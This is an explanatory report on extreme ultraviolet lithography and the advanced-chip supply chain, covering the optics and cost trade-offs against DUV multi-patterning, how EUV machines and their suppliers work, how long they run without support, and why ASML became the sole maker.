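# The supply chain for advanced chips and its dependence on EUV lithography

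## What is EUV lithography, and why do the most advanced chips need it?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including the processors used to train and run AI models. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines. Its customers are the few firms that still compete to make the most advanced chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel in the United States.

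Chipmakers began using EUV in volume production at the end of the 2010s. Until then, they made every advanced chip with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nm in the most advanced DUV machines. DUV machines still print the coarser layers of the newest chips, and they can print very fine layers if the chipmaker exposes the same layer several times. Chipmakers therefore need EUV partly because of physics and partly because of cost, time and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

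### From wafer to AI accelerator

A fab (a chip factory) makes many chips at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. The fab deposits a thin film on the wafer, covers the film with a light-sensitive coating called resist, and loads the wafer into a lithography machine. The machine shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, and projects the pattern onto the resist at a quarter of its size. It exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time. A chemical developer then washes away the resist where the light fell (some resists work the other way round), and etching removes the film wherever no resist protects it, which leaves the pattern in the film. Between these steps the fab also heats the wafer, polishes it flat and implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced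 Technology Nodes* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes these three operations in its simulation of a modern process.

Then the cycle begins again. A modern chip may have fifteen to twenty layers and typically takes around fifty rounds of lithography, according to *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019), since one layer can need several masks. The transistors are at the bottom, and a dozen or more layers of metal wiring above connect them. The wires are thinnest and closest together near the transistors and get wider towards the top. Fabs therefore use EUV for the layers that are hardest to print and DUV for the rest. ASML expects chipmakers to need both kinds of machine for many years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*, so losing either kind would stop production at an advanced fab.

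After the last layer, the fab cuts the wafer into separate chips. To make an AI accelerator, manufacturers mount a processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries signals between them. This lets the processor draw data from memory fast enough to keep its circuits busy. The process is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerator combines two processor chips with eight HBM stacks, and TSMC aims to join ten large chips with twenty stacks by 2028, according to Techzine's *TSMC*.

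### Why "3 nm" measures nothing on the chip

Chipmakers market each generation of their process as a node, such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". According to Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, the number used to match both the length of a transistor's gate (the part that switches the current) and the half-pitch of the metal wiring. Half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, which is about the width of one line where lines and gaps are equally wide. The two dimensions began to differ in the mid-1990s. Transistors at the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. When Intel reached "22 nm" in 2011, its gates were 26 nm long and its wiring had a half-pitch of 40 nm.

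The gap has since widened. On the 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian research institute, the "2 nm" node has metal wires at a pitch of 22 nm and transistor gates at a pitch of 48 nm (*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026). Node names also can't be compared between companies. Intel's "10 nm" packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's "7 nm", according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. Gwennap's *Nanometer Nonsense* criticised both leading foundries (companies that make chips designed by others) for letting customers advertise 5 nm technology as 4 nm. Whether a layer needs EUV depends on its pitch, not on the node name, which only gives the order of one company's generations.

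### How fine a line light can print

Optics set a lower limit on the pitch that one exposure can produce. Engineers calculate it with the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures the range of angles over which the optics collect light. Fine detail on a mask scatters light at steep angles, and a lens that misses this light cannot reproduce the detail. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as how the light strikes the mask and how the resist behaves. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

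The best DUV machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion, which lifts the NA above 1, the most that is possible in air. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives an NA of 1.35 for these machines and 0.55 for the newest EUV ones, known as high-NA. With values of k1 that fabs can reach in practice, the formula gives:

- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
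- Standard EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm
- High-NA EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.55 ≈ 8 nm

EUV's NA of 0.33 is about a quarter of the immersion value, but its wavelength is fourteen times shorter, so it can print lines roughly three times finer. Better engineering of DUV cannot close that gap in a single exposure, because even at the limiting k1 of 0.25, immersion can only reach 36 nm.

Chip designers care about pitch, which is twice the half-pitch. The smallest pitch a single exposure can print is about 80 nm with immersion DUV, 26 nm with standard EUV and 16 nm with high-NA EUV. A standard EUV machine therefore cannot print wires at a 22 nm pitch in one exposure, and neither can a DUV machine.

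### Printing one layer several times

The limit applies to a single exposure, but multi-patterning techniques can give a finished layer a finer pattern than one exposure alone could print.

The simplest version divides the pattern between two masks. Suppose the design calls for parallel lines every 40 nm, but the machine can print lines no closer than 80 nm apart. The fab prints every second line and etches it into the wafer, then applies new resist and prints the remaining lines, shifted by 40 nm. If the second image lands a few nanometres off, the gaps between lines alternate between too wide and too narrow.

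Self-aligned patterning avoids a second exposure for the lines themselves. The fab prints a row of ridges at a pitch of 80 nm and coats the ridges and the floor between them with an even film. It then etches straight down until only the film on the sides of the ridges is left, and dissolves the ridges. This leaves two thin walls for each ridge, at a pitch of 40 nm. If the fab treats these walls as new ridges and repeats the sequence, the pitch falls to 20 nm. This is called quadruple patterning. imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* applied it to metal lines, starting from a pattern made with an immersion machine. Yang and colleagues also put the limit of quadruple patterning at 20 nm.

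DUV with quadruple patterning can space lines more tightly than the 26 nm of a single standard EUV exposure, so it can produce the dimensions of advanced chips. But quadruple patterning produces parallel stripes. A circuit needs wires that start and stop, so the fab must use additional masks to cut the stripes in the right places.

### What the extra exposures cost

The best worked comparison comes from imec (2018), which compared an all-immersion process with EUV for wiring at a pitch of about 32 nm. Printing the cuts with EUV and leaving the lines to immersion removed roughly 60 percent of the process steps. Printing everything in single EUV exposures removed roughly 80 percent, and could save days or weeks on each batch of wafers. The effect on cost was smaller, because EUV exposures are expensive and offset much of the saving from the removed steps. Using EUV for the cuts and the vias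 (the vertical connections between layers) made a wafer 20 percent cheaper, and using it for the lines as well made it about 3 percent cheaper again. imec, which works closely with ASML, calculated these figures before EUV was in volume production.

Each added exposure also has to line up with the pattern already on the wafer, and the accuracy of that alignment is called overlay. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, a pattern fails if an edge lands more than 3 nm from its intended place in one direction or more than 0.5 nm in the other. The added steps also lower yield, because losses compound. If every process step spoiled one chip in a thousand, a hundred extra steps would spoil almost a tenth of the chips.

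Some analysts doubt that EUV is cheaper than DUV. A SemiWiki contributor calculates that two DUV exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and that even four use slightly less energy. The dispute is largely about how many DUV exposures one EUV exposure replaces. If it replaces two, the sceptics are probably right. But AnandTech's *TSMC* put the usual figure in 2020 at three or four. With that many exposures, the delay and alignment errors, which an energy comparison leaves out, matter a lot.

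EUV is prone to random defects. Each EUV photon carries about fourteen times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains far fewer of them, and they arrive at random. Some spots receive too few, which leaves a broken line or a missing hole. A fab can reduce these defects by raising the dose, but then each wafer spends longer in a very expensive machine. Mask specialist Kevin Lucas told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV*, that a single exposure at the tightest pitches may need more than twice the dose of a looser one, in which case two quick exposures can cost less than one slow one. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) therefore concluded that EUV will not replace multi-patterning, and that chipmakers will choose layer by layer.

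### Where EUV began to pay

Chips can be made at 7 nm without EUV, though people often describe that node as the limit. TSMC began volume production of its first 7 nm process, N7, in April 2018 using only DUV (Shilov, 2018, *TSMC*), and Chinese fabs without EUV have since relied on multi-patterning. A second version, N7+, followed in the second quarter of 2019 and used EUV on a few layers. TSMC (2019) reported that its yield was similar to N7's and its density 15 to 20 percent higher. Samsung used EUV at 7 nm from the start. EUV first became worthwhile at 7 nm, and it became the normal method at later nodes.

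The number of EUV layers shows how quickly that happened. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* gives the early TSMC figures, and SemiAnalysis covers the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process. *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* gives an estimate for TSMC's 2 nm process, and TrendForce collects press reports on Samsung and on memory.

| Process | EUV layers | Source |
|---|---|---|
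| TSMC N7 | 0 | Shilov |
| TSMC N7+ | up to 4 | van Gerven |
| TSMC N5 | up to 14 | van Gerven |
| TSMC N3, first version | about 25 | SemiAnalysis |
| TSMC N2 | 20 or more (estimate) | *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* |
| Samsung 1.4 nm | over 30 (expected) | TrendForce |
| Samsung DRAM, sixth-generation 10 nm class | up to 7 | TrendForce |
| SK Hynix DRAM, same class | 5 | TrendForce |

If each of N3's 25 EUV layers were made with three or four DUV exposures instead, those layers would need 75 to 100 exposures, more than an entire chip needed a few years earlier. The true number would probably be higher, because the ratio comes from nodes with larger features. The layer count also understates how much the EUV machines are used, because a layer that needs EUV double patterning takes two EUV passes (exposures of the whole wafer).

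The DRAM rows matter for AI because HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips, so both the memory and the processor in an accelerator depend on EUV. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that ASML expects the number of EUV exposures in DRAM to rise from five in 2025 to between seven and ten in 2030, or fewer if memory makers adopt high-NA machines.

### High-NA and the return of the same choice

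Standard EUV can no longer print the tightest pitches in a single exposure, a limit that immersion DUV reached a decade ago. Chipmakers can either print those layers twice or buy a high-NA EUV machine, which prints finer features. Storms (2025), speaking for ASML, which sells the machines, says high-NA cuts the patterning cost of critical layers by 20 to 35 percent. However, high-NA optics halve the area that one exposure covers, from 26 by 33 mm to 26 by 16.5 mm. A processor that fills the larger field would have to be printed in two precisely stitched exposures or redesigned as several smaller chips.

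Adoption has started on a small scale. Ten high-NA machines were running at four customers in September 2026, and three more were on their way or being installed (Huang, 2026, *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*). Intel uses them in volume production for some layers of its Panther Lake processors. Intel and ASML count more than a million wafers so far, including those for testing and research (Evertiq, 2026, *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone*).

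### What makes a supply chain fragile

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that AI depends on geographically concentrated supplies of semiconductors and manufacturing equipment, and that control over such bottlenecks may give states and companies power. The dependence is real, but concentration alone does not make a supply chain fragile. A chain is fragile only when few suppliers or places provide an input, replacing them takes a long time, and buyers have no adequate substitute in the meantime.

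The time to survive is how long production can continue without an input, which depends on stocks and substitutes. The time to recover is how long it takes to restore or replace that input. A disruption reduces output when the time to recover is longer than the time to survive. For example, suppose a chemical comes from a single plant and fabs hold three months of stock. If another firm could start producing it within a month, a fire at the plant would cost money but would not reduce chip output. If a new plant were needed and took a year, fabs would lose nine months of output.

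Multi-patterning with DUV machines replaces EUV better for some processes than for others. If TSMC had lost its EUV machines in 2019, it could have returned to its original N7 process, which used DUV, and made slightly less dense chips at a similar yield. It couldn't do the same for N3 today, because N3 has no DUV version.

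## How does an EUV machine work, and who makes its parts?

An EUV machine makes its 13.5 nm light from plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, because no lamp or ordinary laser gives enough light at that wavelength to print chips. A laser turns droplets of tin into plasma, a curved mirror collects the light, and more mirrors carry it to the mask and on to the wafer. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps almost all gas out of the light's path and uses mirrors where a DUV machine has lenses.

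### From tin droplet to wafer

A droplet generator melts tin, and gas pressure pushes the liquid through a filter and a fine nozzle. Vibration breaks the jet into tiny drops, and about a hundred of them merge in flight to form each droplet that the laser hits (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, 2017). These droplets are about 25 micrometres wide, a third of the width of a human hair, and travel at 70 metres a second, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Older machines use 50,000 droplets a second and newer ones 60,000. The droplets must be about 1.5 mm apart so that the blast from one doesn't deform the next.

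Two pulses from a powerful carbon dioxide laser strike each droplet. A weak pulse flattens it into a pancake about as wide as the laser beam, and a much stronger one turns the pancake into plasma. Adding the weak pulse raised the share of laser energy converted into usable EUV light from about 1 percent to between 5 and 6 percent.

The plasma strips up to 13 electrons from each tin atom, and the resulting ions emit strongly around 13.5 nm. Published plasma temperatures vary. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* gives 220,000°C, and ASML gives about 500,000 K. The optimum temperature in *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency via simultaneous dual-beam 2-µm laser* (Nagahama, Nishimiya and colleagues, 2026) works out at about 350,000 K.

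A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector surrounds part of the plasma, with a hole in the middle for the laser beam. It focuses the EUV light onto a small opening, the intermediate focus, where the source ends and the scanner (the part that prints) begins. The plasma also throws tin at the collector, so the source contains hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The hydrogen slows the tin ions and reacts with tin on the mirror to form a gas that pumps remove. The hydrogen may absorb 20 to 30 percent of the EUV light, but engineers accept this because the collector would not last without the hydrogen.

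No single surface reflects much EUV light, so each mirror carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, up to 100 in all. Each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, or nearly 7 nm, so the weak reflections from successive pairs arrive in step and reinforce one another. The mirror reflects well only in a narrow band around 13.5 nm, and light from the plasma at most other wavelengths is lost.

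Inside the scanner, a set of mirrors called the illuminator shapes the beam and spreads it evenly over part of the mask. The mask is also a multilayer mirror, covered with an absorbing film into which the mask maker has etched the circuit pattern. The light strikes the mask at 6 degrees from the vertical, which keeps the reflected beam clear of the incoming one. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) describes this angle as the industry standard. The projection optics then focus a reduced image of the pattern on the wafer.

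The machine lights only a narrow strip of the mask at any moment. To print a whole field, it sweeps the mask through the light in one direction and the wafer in the other, then moves the wafer to the next field and repeats the sweep. The mask has to travel four times as fast as the wafer, because its pattern is four times as large.

### The light budget

Between the intermediate focus and the wafer, light reflects off four mirrors in the illuminator, the mask, and six mirrors in the projection optics. If each surface reflects 70 percent, the share that reaches the wafer is

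0.7^11 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent. At the 65 percent that Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, assumes, it would be less than 1 percent.

Better mirror coatings can't recover much of the lost light. Van Gerven (2017) put the record reflectivity at 70.3 percent and the theoretical maximum at 74 percent, and even eleven surfaces at that maximum would pass less than 4 percent of the light. Removing a mirror helps more, because it lets through 43 percent more light. ZEISS cut the illuminator from four mirrors to three for high-NA machines, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

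Removing many mirrors is harder, because they are shaped to correct one another's distortions. Shintake's proposed machine has two mirrors in the illuminator and two in the projection optics, and would pass about 13 times as much light as a standard machine. But its numerical aperture (NA) would be only 0.2 over a 20 mm field, which gives a half-pitch of 24 nm, compared with 13 nm for standard EUV. Es'kin and colleagues propose a two-mirror system with a far higher NA, but it has so far only been simulated.

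Most of the energy is lost before the light reaches the scanner. Fomenkov and colleagues give the power needed to print 100 wafers an hour, the industry's target in 2017. The first row below uses the laser efficiency of about 3 percent that Nagahama and colleagues report, and the third uses a conversion efficiency of 5 percent.

| Stage | Power |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the drive laser | about 670 kW |
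| Laser light | over 20 kW |
| EUV light from the plasma | about 1 kW |
| EUV light entering the scanner | over 200 W |
| EUV light at the wafer | over 0.55 W |

Less than a millionth of the electricity arrives at the wafer as EUV light. Eleven reflections would leave 2 percent of the 200 W, or 4 W, so they don't explain all of the final drop. The rest of the loss probably comes from filters, from mirrors that reach their best reflectivity only at the right wavelength and angle, and from the pellicle, a thin dust cover over the mask that the light must cross twice. Newer machines need more electricity. Nagahama and colleagues cite up to 33,600 kWh a day for the first high-NA model, an average of 1.4 MW.

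Source power governs throughput because the resist needs a fixed dose of light. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) describes the standard throughput test, in which a wafer has 96 fields of 26 by 33 mm and each square centimetre receives 20 millijoules, or about 16.5 joules per wafer. A half-watt beam takes 33 seconds to deliver that energy, and a one-watt beam takes half as long. Chipmakers can also use extra power to raise the dose, which reduces random defects but doesn't speed up the machine.

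Early EUV sources produced 10 W in 2011, and ASML began shipping 250 W sources at the end of 2017. The most powerful source in industrial use produces 600 W, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. Throughput has risen less steeply. The NXE:3600D printed 160 wafers an hour in 2021, and its successor, the NXE:3800E, prints 220, according to Hummler, an ASML engineer. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML expects 330 an hour from a 1,000 W source by 2030. Throughput would rise by half for nearly twice the power, because the machine also spends time loading wafers, aligning them and moving from field to field, and extra power helps less as these steps take up more of each hour.

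### Who makes the main modules

ASML designs the machine as a whole and puts it together, but it buys the optics and the drive laser from two German companies.

| Module | Maker | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer (owned by ASML) | San Diego, California |
| Drive laser | TRUMPF | Ditzingen, Germany |
| Illuminator and projection optics | ZEISS SMT | Oberkochen, Germany |
| Mask stage | ASML | Wilton, Connecticut |
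| Wafer stage and final assembly | ASML | Veldhoven, Netherlands |

EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026) includes the company sites for the laser and the optics. The transcript of an interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gives "Wilmington" as the site for the mask stage, but ASML's Connecticut factory is in Wilton.

**Light source.** Developers settled on tin droplets and carbon dioxide lasers in 2006 but did not ship a 250 W source until 2017. Much of the difficulty is that improving one part requires changes to others. A stronger laser pulse makes a stronger blast, so the droplets must fly faster and further apart, which takes a higher gas pressure in the droplet generator. The blast also heats and thins the hydrogen just where the collector needs it for protection. A rival source would have to meet the scanner's requirements for power, purity,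 size of the glowing spot, steadiness and lifetime all at once. Van Gerven names three companies trying other methods: Substrate, Tau Systems and xLight.

**Drive laser.** The TRUMPF amplifier boosts a weak laser pulse more than 10,000-fold over five stages, to an average power of over 30 kW, according to TRUMPF's *Flashes of light in a vacuum*. The shape of each pulse, as well as its power, determines how much EUV light the tin gives off, so a buyer who changed lasers would have to tune the source again.

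The most likely replacement is a solid-state laser with a wavelength of 2 micrometres, which turns 10 to 15 percent of its electricity into light. But the one Nagahama and colleagues cite had reached only 270 W, about a hundredth of the power needed. Fibre lasers at this wavelength have passed 1 kW. TRUMPF is developing a 2-micrometre laser for EUV, so ASML might well keep the same supplier even if the technology changes.

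**Optics.** The illuminator and projection optics of a standard machine weigh 3.5 tonnes and contain 35,000 parts. The high-NA version weighs more than 18 tonnes and contains about 65,000 parts, according to ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV*. The mirrors are the hardest part to make. Roughness scatters light and blurs the image, so ZEISS has to polish each mirror to within the thickness of an atom. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be 0.1 mm high according to ZEISS and 1 mm according to ASML, so the comparison is only a rough guide. ZEISS says each mirror must also hold its angle steadily enough to aim a laser at a golf ball on the Moon.

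The small market is another obstacle to a second supplier. ZEISS delivered its first production set of mirrors in 2012 and has delivered a little over 300 sets since. A newcomer would have to learn to polish, coat and measure the mirrors, then recover the cost in a market of a few dozen sets a year that ZEISS already supplies.

The stages that carry the mask and the wafer have to accelerate hard and then follow each other almost perfectly, in a vacuum. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, recalls accelerations of about nine times gravity. Fomenkov's slides give a limit of 2 nm for overlay error, the misalignment between layers, when two different machines print them. The stages can use up only part of that limit because the optics and the wafer also add errors. The stages also depend on ZEISS, which lists the rigid mirror blocks used to align the mask and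 the wafer among its EUV components.

Much of this information comes from the makers, who have reason to stress how difficult their work is, but the optics papers support what they say about the physical demands. The papers show that a second supplier would need years of development and a scanner maker willing to redesign and requalify the machine around its part, but they don't show that a second supplier is impossible.

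### Taking a machine apart and rebuilding it

ASML builds and tests each machine in Veldhoven, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, and then rebuilds and tests it again. Patel says this takes "many, many months". The machine is far too large to ship whole, and its mirrors, stages and laser have to be aligned with one another in their final positions.

The drive laser usually stands on the floor below the scanner, with its power supplies and cooling equipment, and the beam travels up through the floor in an enclosed path. A fab not designed for this layout may need considerable construction before it can install a machine.

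A machine therefore adds nothing to chip output for months after it leaves the factory, so new deliveries would be slow to replace machines lost in a disruption. An owner who wanted to move an installed machine out of danger would have to go through the same procedure, presumably with help from ASML's engineers.

### What keeps a machine running

An installed machine needs replacement parts, control software and engineers who can repair it. Sensors track the droplets and the laser beam, and the software uses their readings to make the two meet tens of thousands of times a second and to keep the dose within half a percent of its target. Existing software would presumably keep working if updates stopped, but repairs are a more immediate problem. The repair times in Fomenkov's slides cover finding the fault, opening the source, replacing the part and restoring the system to full performance.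 This last step requires people who know how to align and recalibrate the system.

Even with full support, EUV machines are often out of service. Chen reports in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* that their availability ranged from 75 to 95 percent in mid-2021. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*, high-NA machines were available 80 percent of the time when they entered production testing, with 90 percent planned by the end of that year.

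There seems to be no public record of an EUV machine running without ASML's parts and engineers, so how quickly one would decline can only be estimated from the parts that wear out. The best documented of these is the collector. A source that fires at 50,000 droplets a second produces 4.3 billion pulses a day. In 2019 the collector lost 0.15 percent of its reflectivity per billion pulses, or a tenth after about 15 days of continuous firing. By 2021 it took 46 days to lose a tenth, and Bits&Chips now reports that sources run for well over a year before the collector needs replacing. Replacing it took 120 hours on early machines and 28 hours on 2018 machines. ASML then redesigned the source to bring this under 8 hours.

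As the collector dims, the machine's output falls gradually. If exposure takes up 60 percent of the machine's time, the typical figure that Fomenkov and colleagues use, losing a tenth of the light lengthens every exposure by a ninth and cuts throughput by about 6 percent. At the 2021 rate of wear, the light would halve after eight to ten months of continuous firing. Throughput would then be down by a little over a third, provided the remaining light was still even enough to print with.

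Other parts can stop the machine outright. If the droplet generator fails, for example, there is no tin and therefore no light. In 2019 droplet generators ran for an average of just over 700 hours, about a month, before they needed attention. Without spare generators, a machine of that generation would probably have stopped within weeks, long before the collector became a serious problem. Later models take in fresh tin while they run, but a blocked nozzle or a failed laser amplifier would still stop them.

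How long a fab could keep its machines running therefore depends heavily on how many spares it holds and which part fails first. A fab with many machines could also strip some for parts to keep the others going. Output would then fall one machine at a time, and the fab's technicians would have to do alignment work that ASML's engineers normally help with.

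## Why does only one company make EUV machines?

ASML did not invent EUV lithography. Nikon and Canon of Japan, which led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s, later tried to build EUV machines too. Canon had given up by 2009, and Nikon stopped in 2011, two years before ASML shipped its first production model.

Four explanations are commonly given for why only ASML makes EUV machines: the machines are extremely hard to build; they cost a great deal to develop and have very few buyers; ASML has the best suppliers and years of experience that no other company has; and governments influenced who could take part. All four contain some truth, but they differ on whether a second company with enough money could enter the market now.

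### The first images and the American consortium

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. According to *Making EUV*, ASML's own history of the project (Hofman, 2022), he built on Russian work on multilayer mirrors from the 1970s. When Kinoshita presented his results in 1986, the audience seemed unwilling to believe him (VerWey, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, 2024). Bell Laboratories proposed similar research to the US government that year, and the reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nm.

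Researchers at three US national laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley) developed the idea with government money until the Department of Energy stopped funding them in the mid-1990s. Intel then paid to keep the researchers together. Its chief executive, Andy Grove, had angrily pounded the table at the proposal to back EUV, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, but gave way because Intel co-founder Gordon Moore saw no alternative.

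In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a consortium called EUV LLC. *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (Semiconductor Digest, 1997) reported that the consortium agreed to pay the laboratories $250 million over three years, covering the full cost of their EUV work, and that other American companies could join for at least $5 million. The founders made chips, not lithography machines, so they needed an equipment company to turn the research into a product.

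In 1997, a task force of SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, ranked EUV fourth, behind one method that used X-rays and two that used beams of electrons or ions. Canon had invested heavily in the X-ray method, which it dropped in 2001. Nikon had backed electron beams and kept trying to commercialise them until 2005, although it also worked on EUV. ASML had an electron-beam project too, but closed it in early 2001 because it expected EUV to print more wafers an hour and to last for more generations of chips.

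### How ASML got access to the American research

The US government's agreement with EUV LLC required participants to use the resulting inventions to support American manufacturing. Japanese companies were then the American chip industry's main competitors, and sharing the research with Nikon or Canon was politically unacceptable. Intel wanted faster progress than American firms could offer, so it pushed for ASML instead.

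ASML joined in 1999, over the objections of some US officials. It promised to build an American factory as large as its Dutch one, to buy 55 percent of the components of its EUV machines from American suppliers, and to share what it learned in EUCLIDES, a European research programme it had started with ZEISS the year before.

Japan ran its own programme from 1998, with government money and ten chipmakers. The Japanese and American consortia began to exchange more technical information in 2001, so Japanese companies were not completely cut off. The programme's researchers reported a prototype in 2002, but by 2003 observers described Japan as trying to catch up.

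ASML then bought Silicon Valley Group (SVG), the fourth-largest lithography company and a long-standing supplier to Intel. The US government approved the purchase in 2001 after a national security review, on condition that ASML sell SVG's mirror-making subsidiary, Tinsley. The deal made ASML the world's largest lithography company, put it in a good position to win Intel's orders, and left the United States with no lithography company of its own.

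### Thirteen years late

ASML shipped two prototypes in 2006, one to imec and one to a research centre in Albany, New York. Nikon announced in 2007 that it would send its first two machines to Intel and to Selete, a Japanese joint venture. Intel had bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep the company committed to EUV, so at least one large customer was willing to pay for a second supplier.

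Immersion and multi-patterning kept DUV useful for longer than the industry had expected, which made EUV less urgent. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. The expected price of an EUV machine also rose, from $15–20 million in 2001 to $120 million in 2010, when ASML delivered its first pre-production model to Samsung. Nikon withdrew from EUV the following year.

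By 2012 ASML was short of cash as well. Intel agreed to invest $4 billion, and TSMC and Samsung $1 billion each. Those totals include what the three customers paid for ASML shares, so they overstate the contributions to research. Late that year ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, because the light source was now the main obstacle.

ASML needed another five years to ship a 250 W source. At that power, a machine could print 125 wafers an hour, enough for chipmakers to use it profitably. Hofman quotes Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, on how angry customers were about the missed targets. Benschop had predicted volume production in 2006, but the first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019.

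### Testing the explanations

Technical difficulty explains the long delay, but not why only one company was left. Nikon also built prototypes. ASML spent most of its time turning a machine that could print a test chip into one that could print more than a hundred wafers an hour, day after day. Nikon dropped out before it got that far, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

**The cost of development** is a better explanation for the withdrawals. VerWey attributes Nikon's exit to rising costs, and only a year later ASML needed its customers' help with the costs. The market could barely support one supplier before the technology worked.

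The market for EUV machines is larger now, but a newcomer would still be at a disadvantage. Suppose it spent $10 billion on development and then sold 20 machines a year for ten years. That is a third of the 60 or so a year that ASML was aiming to build in 2022. Each machine would have to recover $50 million of development cost. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of an EUV machine at $225 million, so development would take up more than a fifth of the price. ASML has already paid for most of its development and could cut its prices in response.

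ASML's exclusive suppliers cannot explain why Nikon left EUV development, because ASML bought Cymer, a light-source maker, after Nikon had left. In the early 2000s ASML was still choosing between possible light-source makers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Japan's EUV programme included three light-source companies, and Nikon and Canon were developing their own optics.

The suppliers matter much more today. ASML reportedly makes only 15 percent of an EUV machine itself and has about 5,000 suppliers. Many of them could presumably also sell to a competitor, but ASML owns Cymer, and ZEISS has been improving its mirrors with ASML for more than two decades. So a newcomer would have to develop its own versions of the parts that took longest to get right.

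US government decisions helped ASML. The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that the refusal to license Japanese companies had prevented "a robust competitive environment" from developing. He was in a good position to judge, but the refusal did not stop Nikon from building machines, and the government did not make Nikon and Canon back other technologies in the 1990s. The government's approval of ASML's purchase of SVG probably mattered as much, since SVG was the only American company that might have competed with ASML using the laboratories' work. But SVG was much smaller than ASML, and there is little reason to think it could have paid for another eighteen years of development.

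Cost therefore seems to best explain why Nikon and Canon left, and government policy helps explain why ASML remained.

### What a rival with ample money would still lack

A new company could overcome the cost problem if its backers had enough money and did not need a profit. The old government decisions would not matter much either. Patents normally last twenty years from filing, so those that came out of EUV LLC before it closed in 2004 should have expired, and the US government now subsidises new lithography companies. Export controls would still hinder a Chinese rival.

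The technical work would still have to be done and the missing experience gained, and money does not speed up either very much. Intel's early spending on EUV was once described as "what felt like infinite money for solving an impossible problem", and the machines were still more than a decade late. After the 2012 investment, ASML had the money, the leading chipmakers as partners and soon its own light-source company, but it still needed another seven years.

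ASML took five years to go from a small project team to a prototype, four more to deliver a pre-production machine, and nine more to put a product on sale. A rival would know from the start that tin droplets work, and could skip many of the ideas that researchers tried and dropped. If that halved every stage, the rival would still need nine years. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that recovering from a complete loss of ASML would take closer to a decade than a year or two, unless the new company could hire ASML's engineers or buy from its suppliers.

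The last stage would be the hardest to shorten because it takes place largely in chipmakers' fabs. Chipmakers have to adapt their masks, resists and design software to a new machine, and the machine's maker has to learn from what goes wrong. Few chipmakers would volunteer for this. Patel and colleagues describe an industry so afraid of setbacks that fabs keep yellow lighting in their lithography areas, even though ordinary light no longer poses any risk to the resist. A chipmaker would let an unproven machine print chips it had promised to customers only if it were very worried about its dependence on ASML.

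### Does high-NA widen the lead?

A rival would also have to catch up with a second generation of EUV machines, known as high-NA. In July 2026 Intel's Panther Lake became the first processor to ship in volume with layers printed by high-NA EUV, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

This shows that high-NA machines are reliable enough for production, but it doesn't show that anyone needs them yet. Intel has qualified the same layers on standard EUV machines with matching yields, so it could make Panther Lake without high-NA. Using high-NA lets Intel get extra output from machines it had already bought and learn how to use them. Intel plans to rely more heavily on high-NA in its next process, 14A, with trial production due in 2028.

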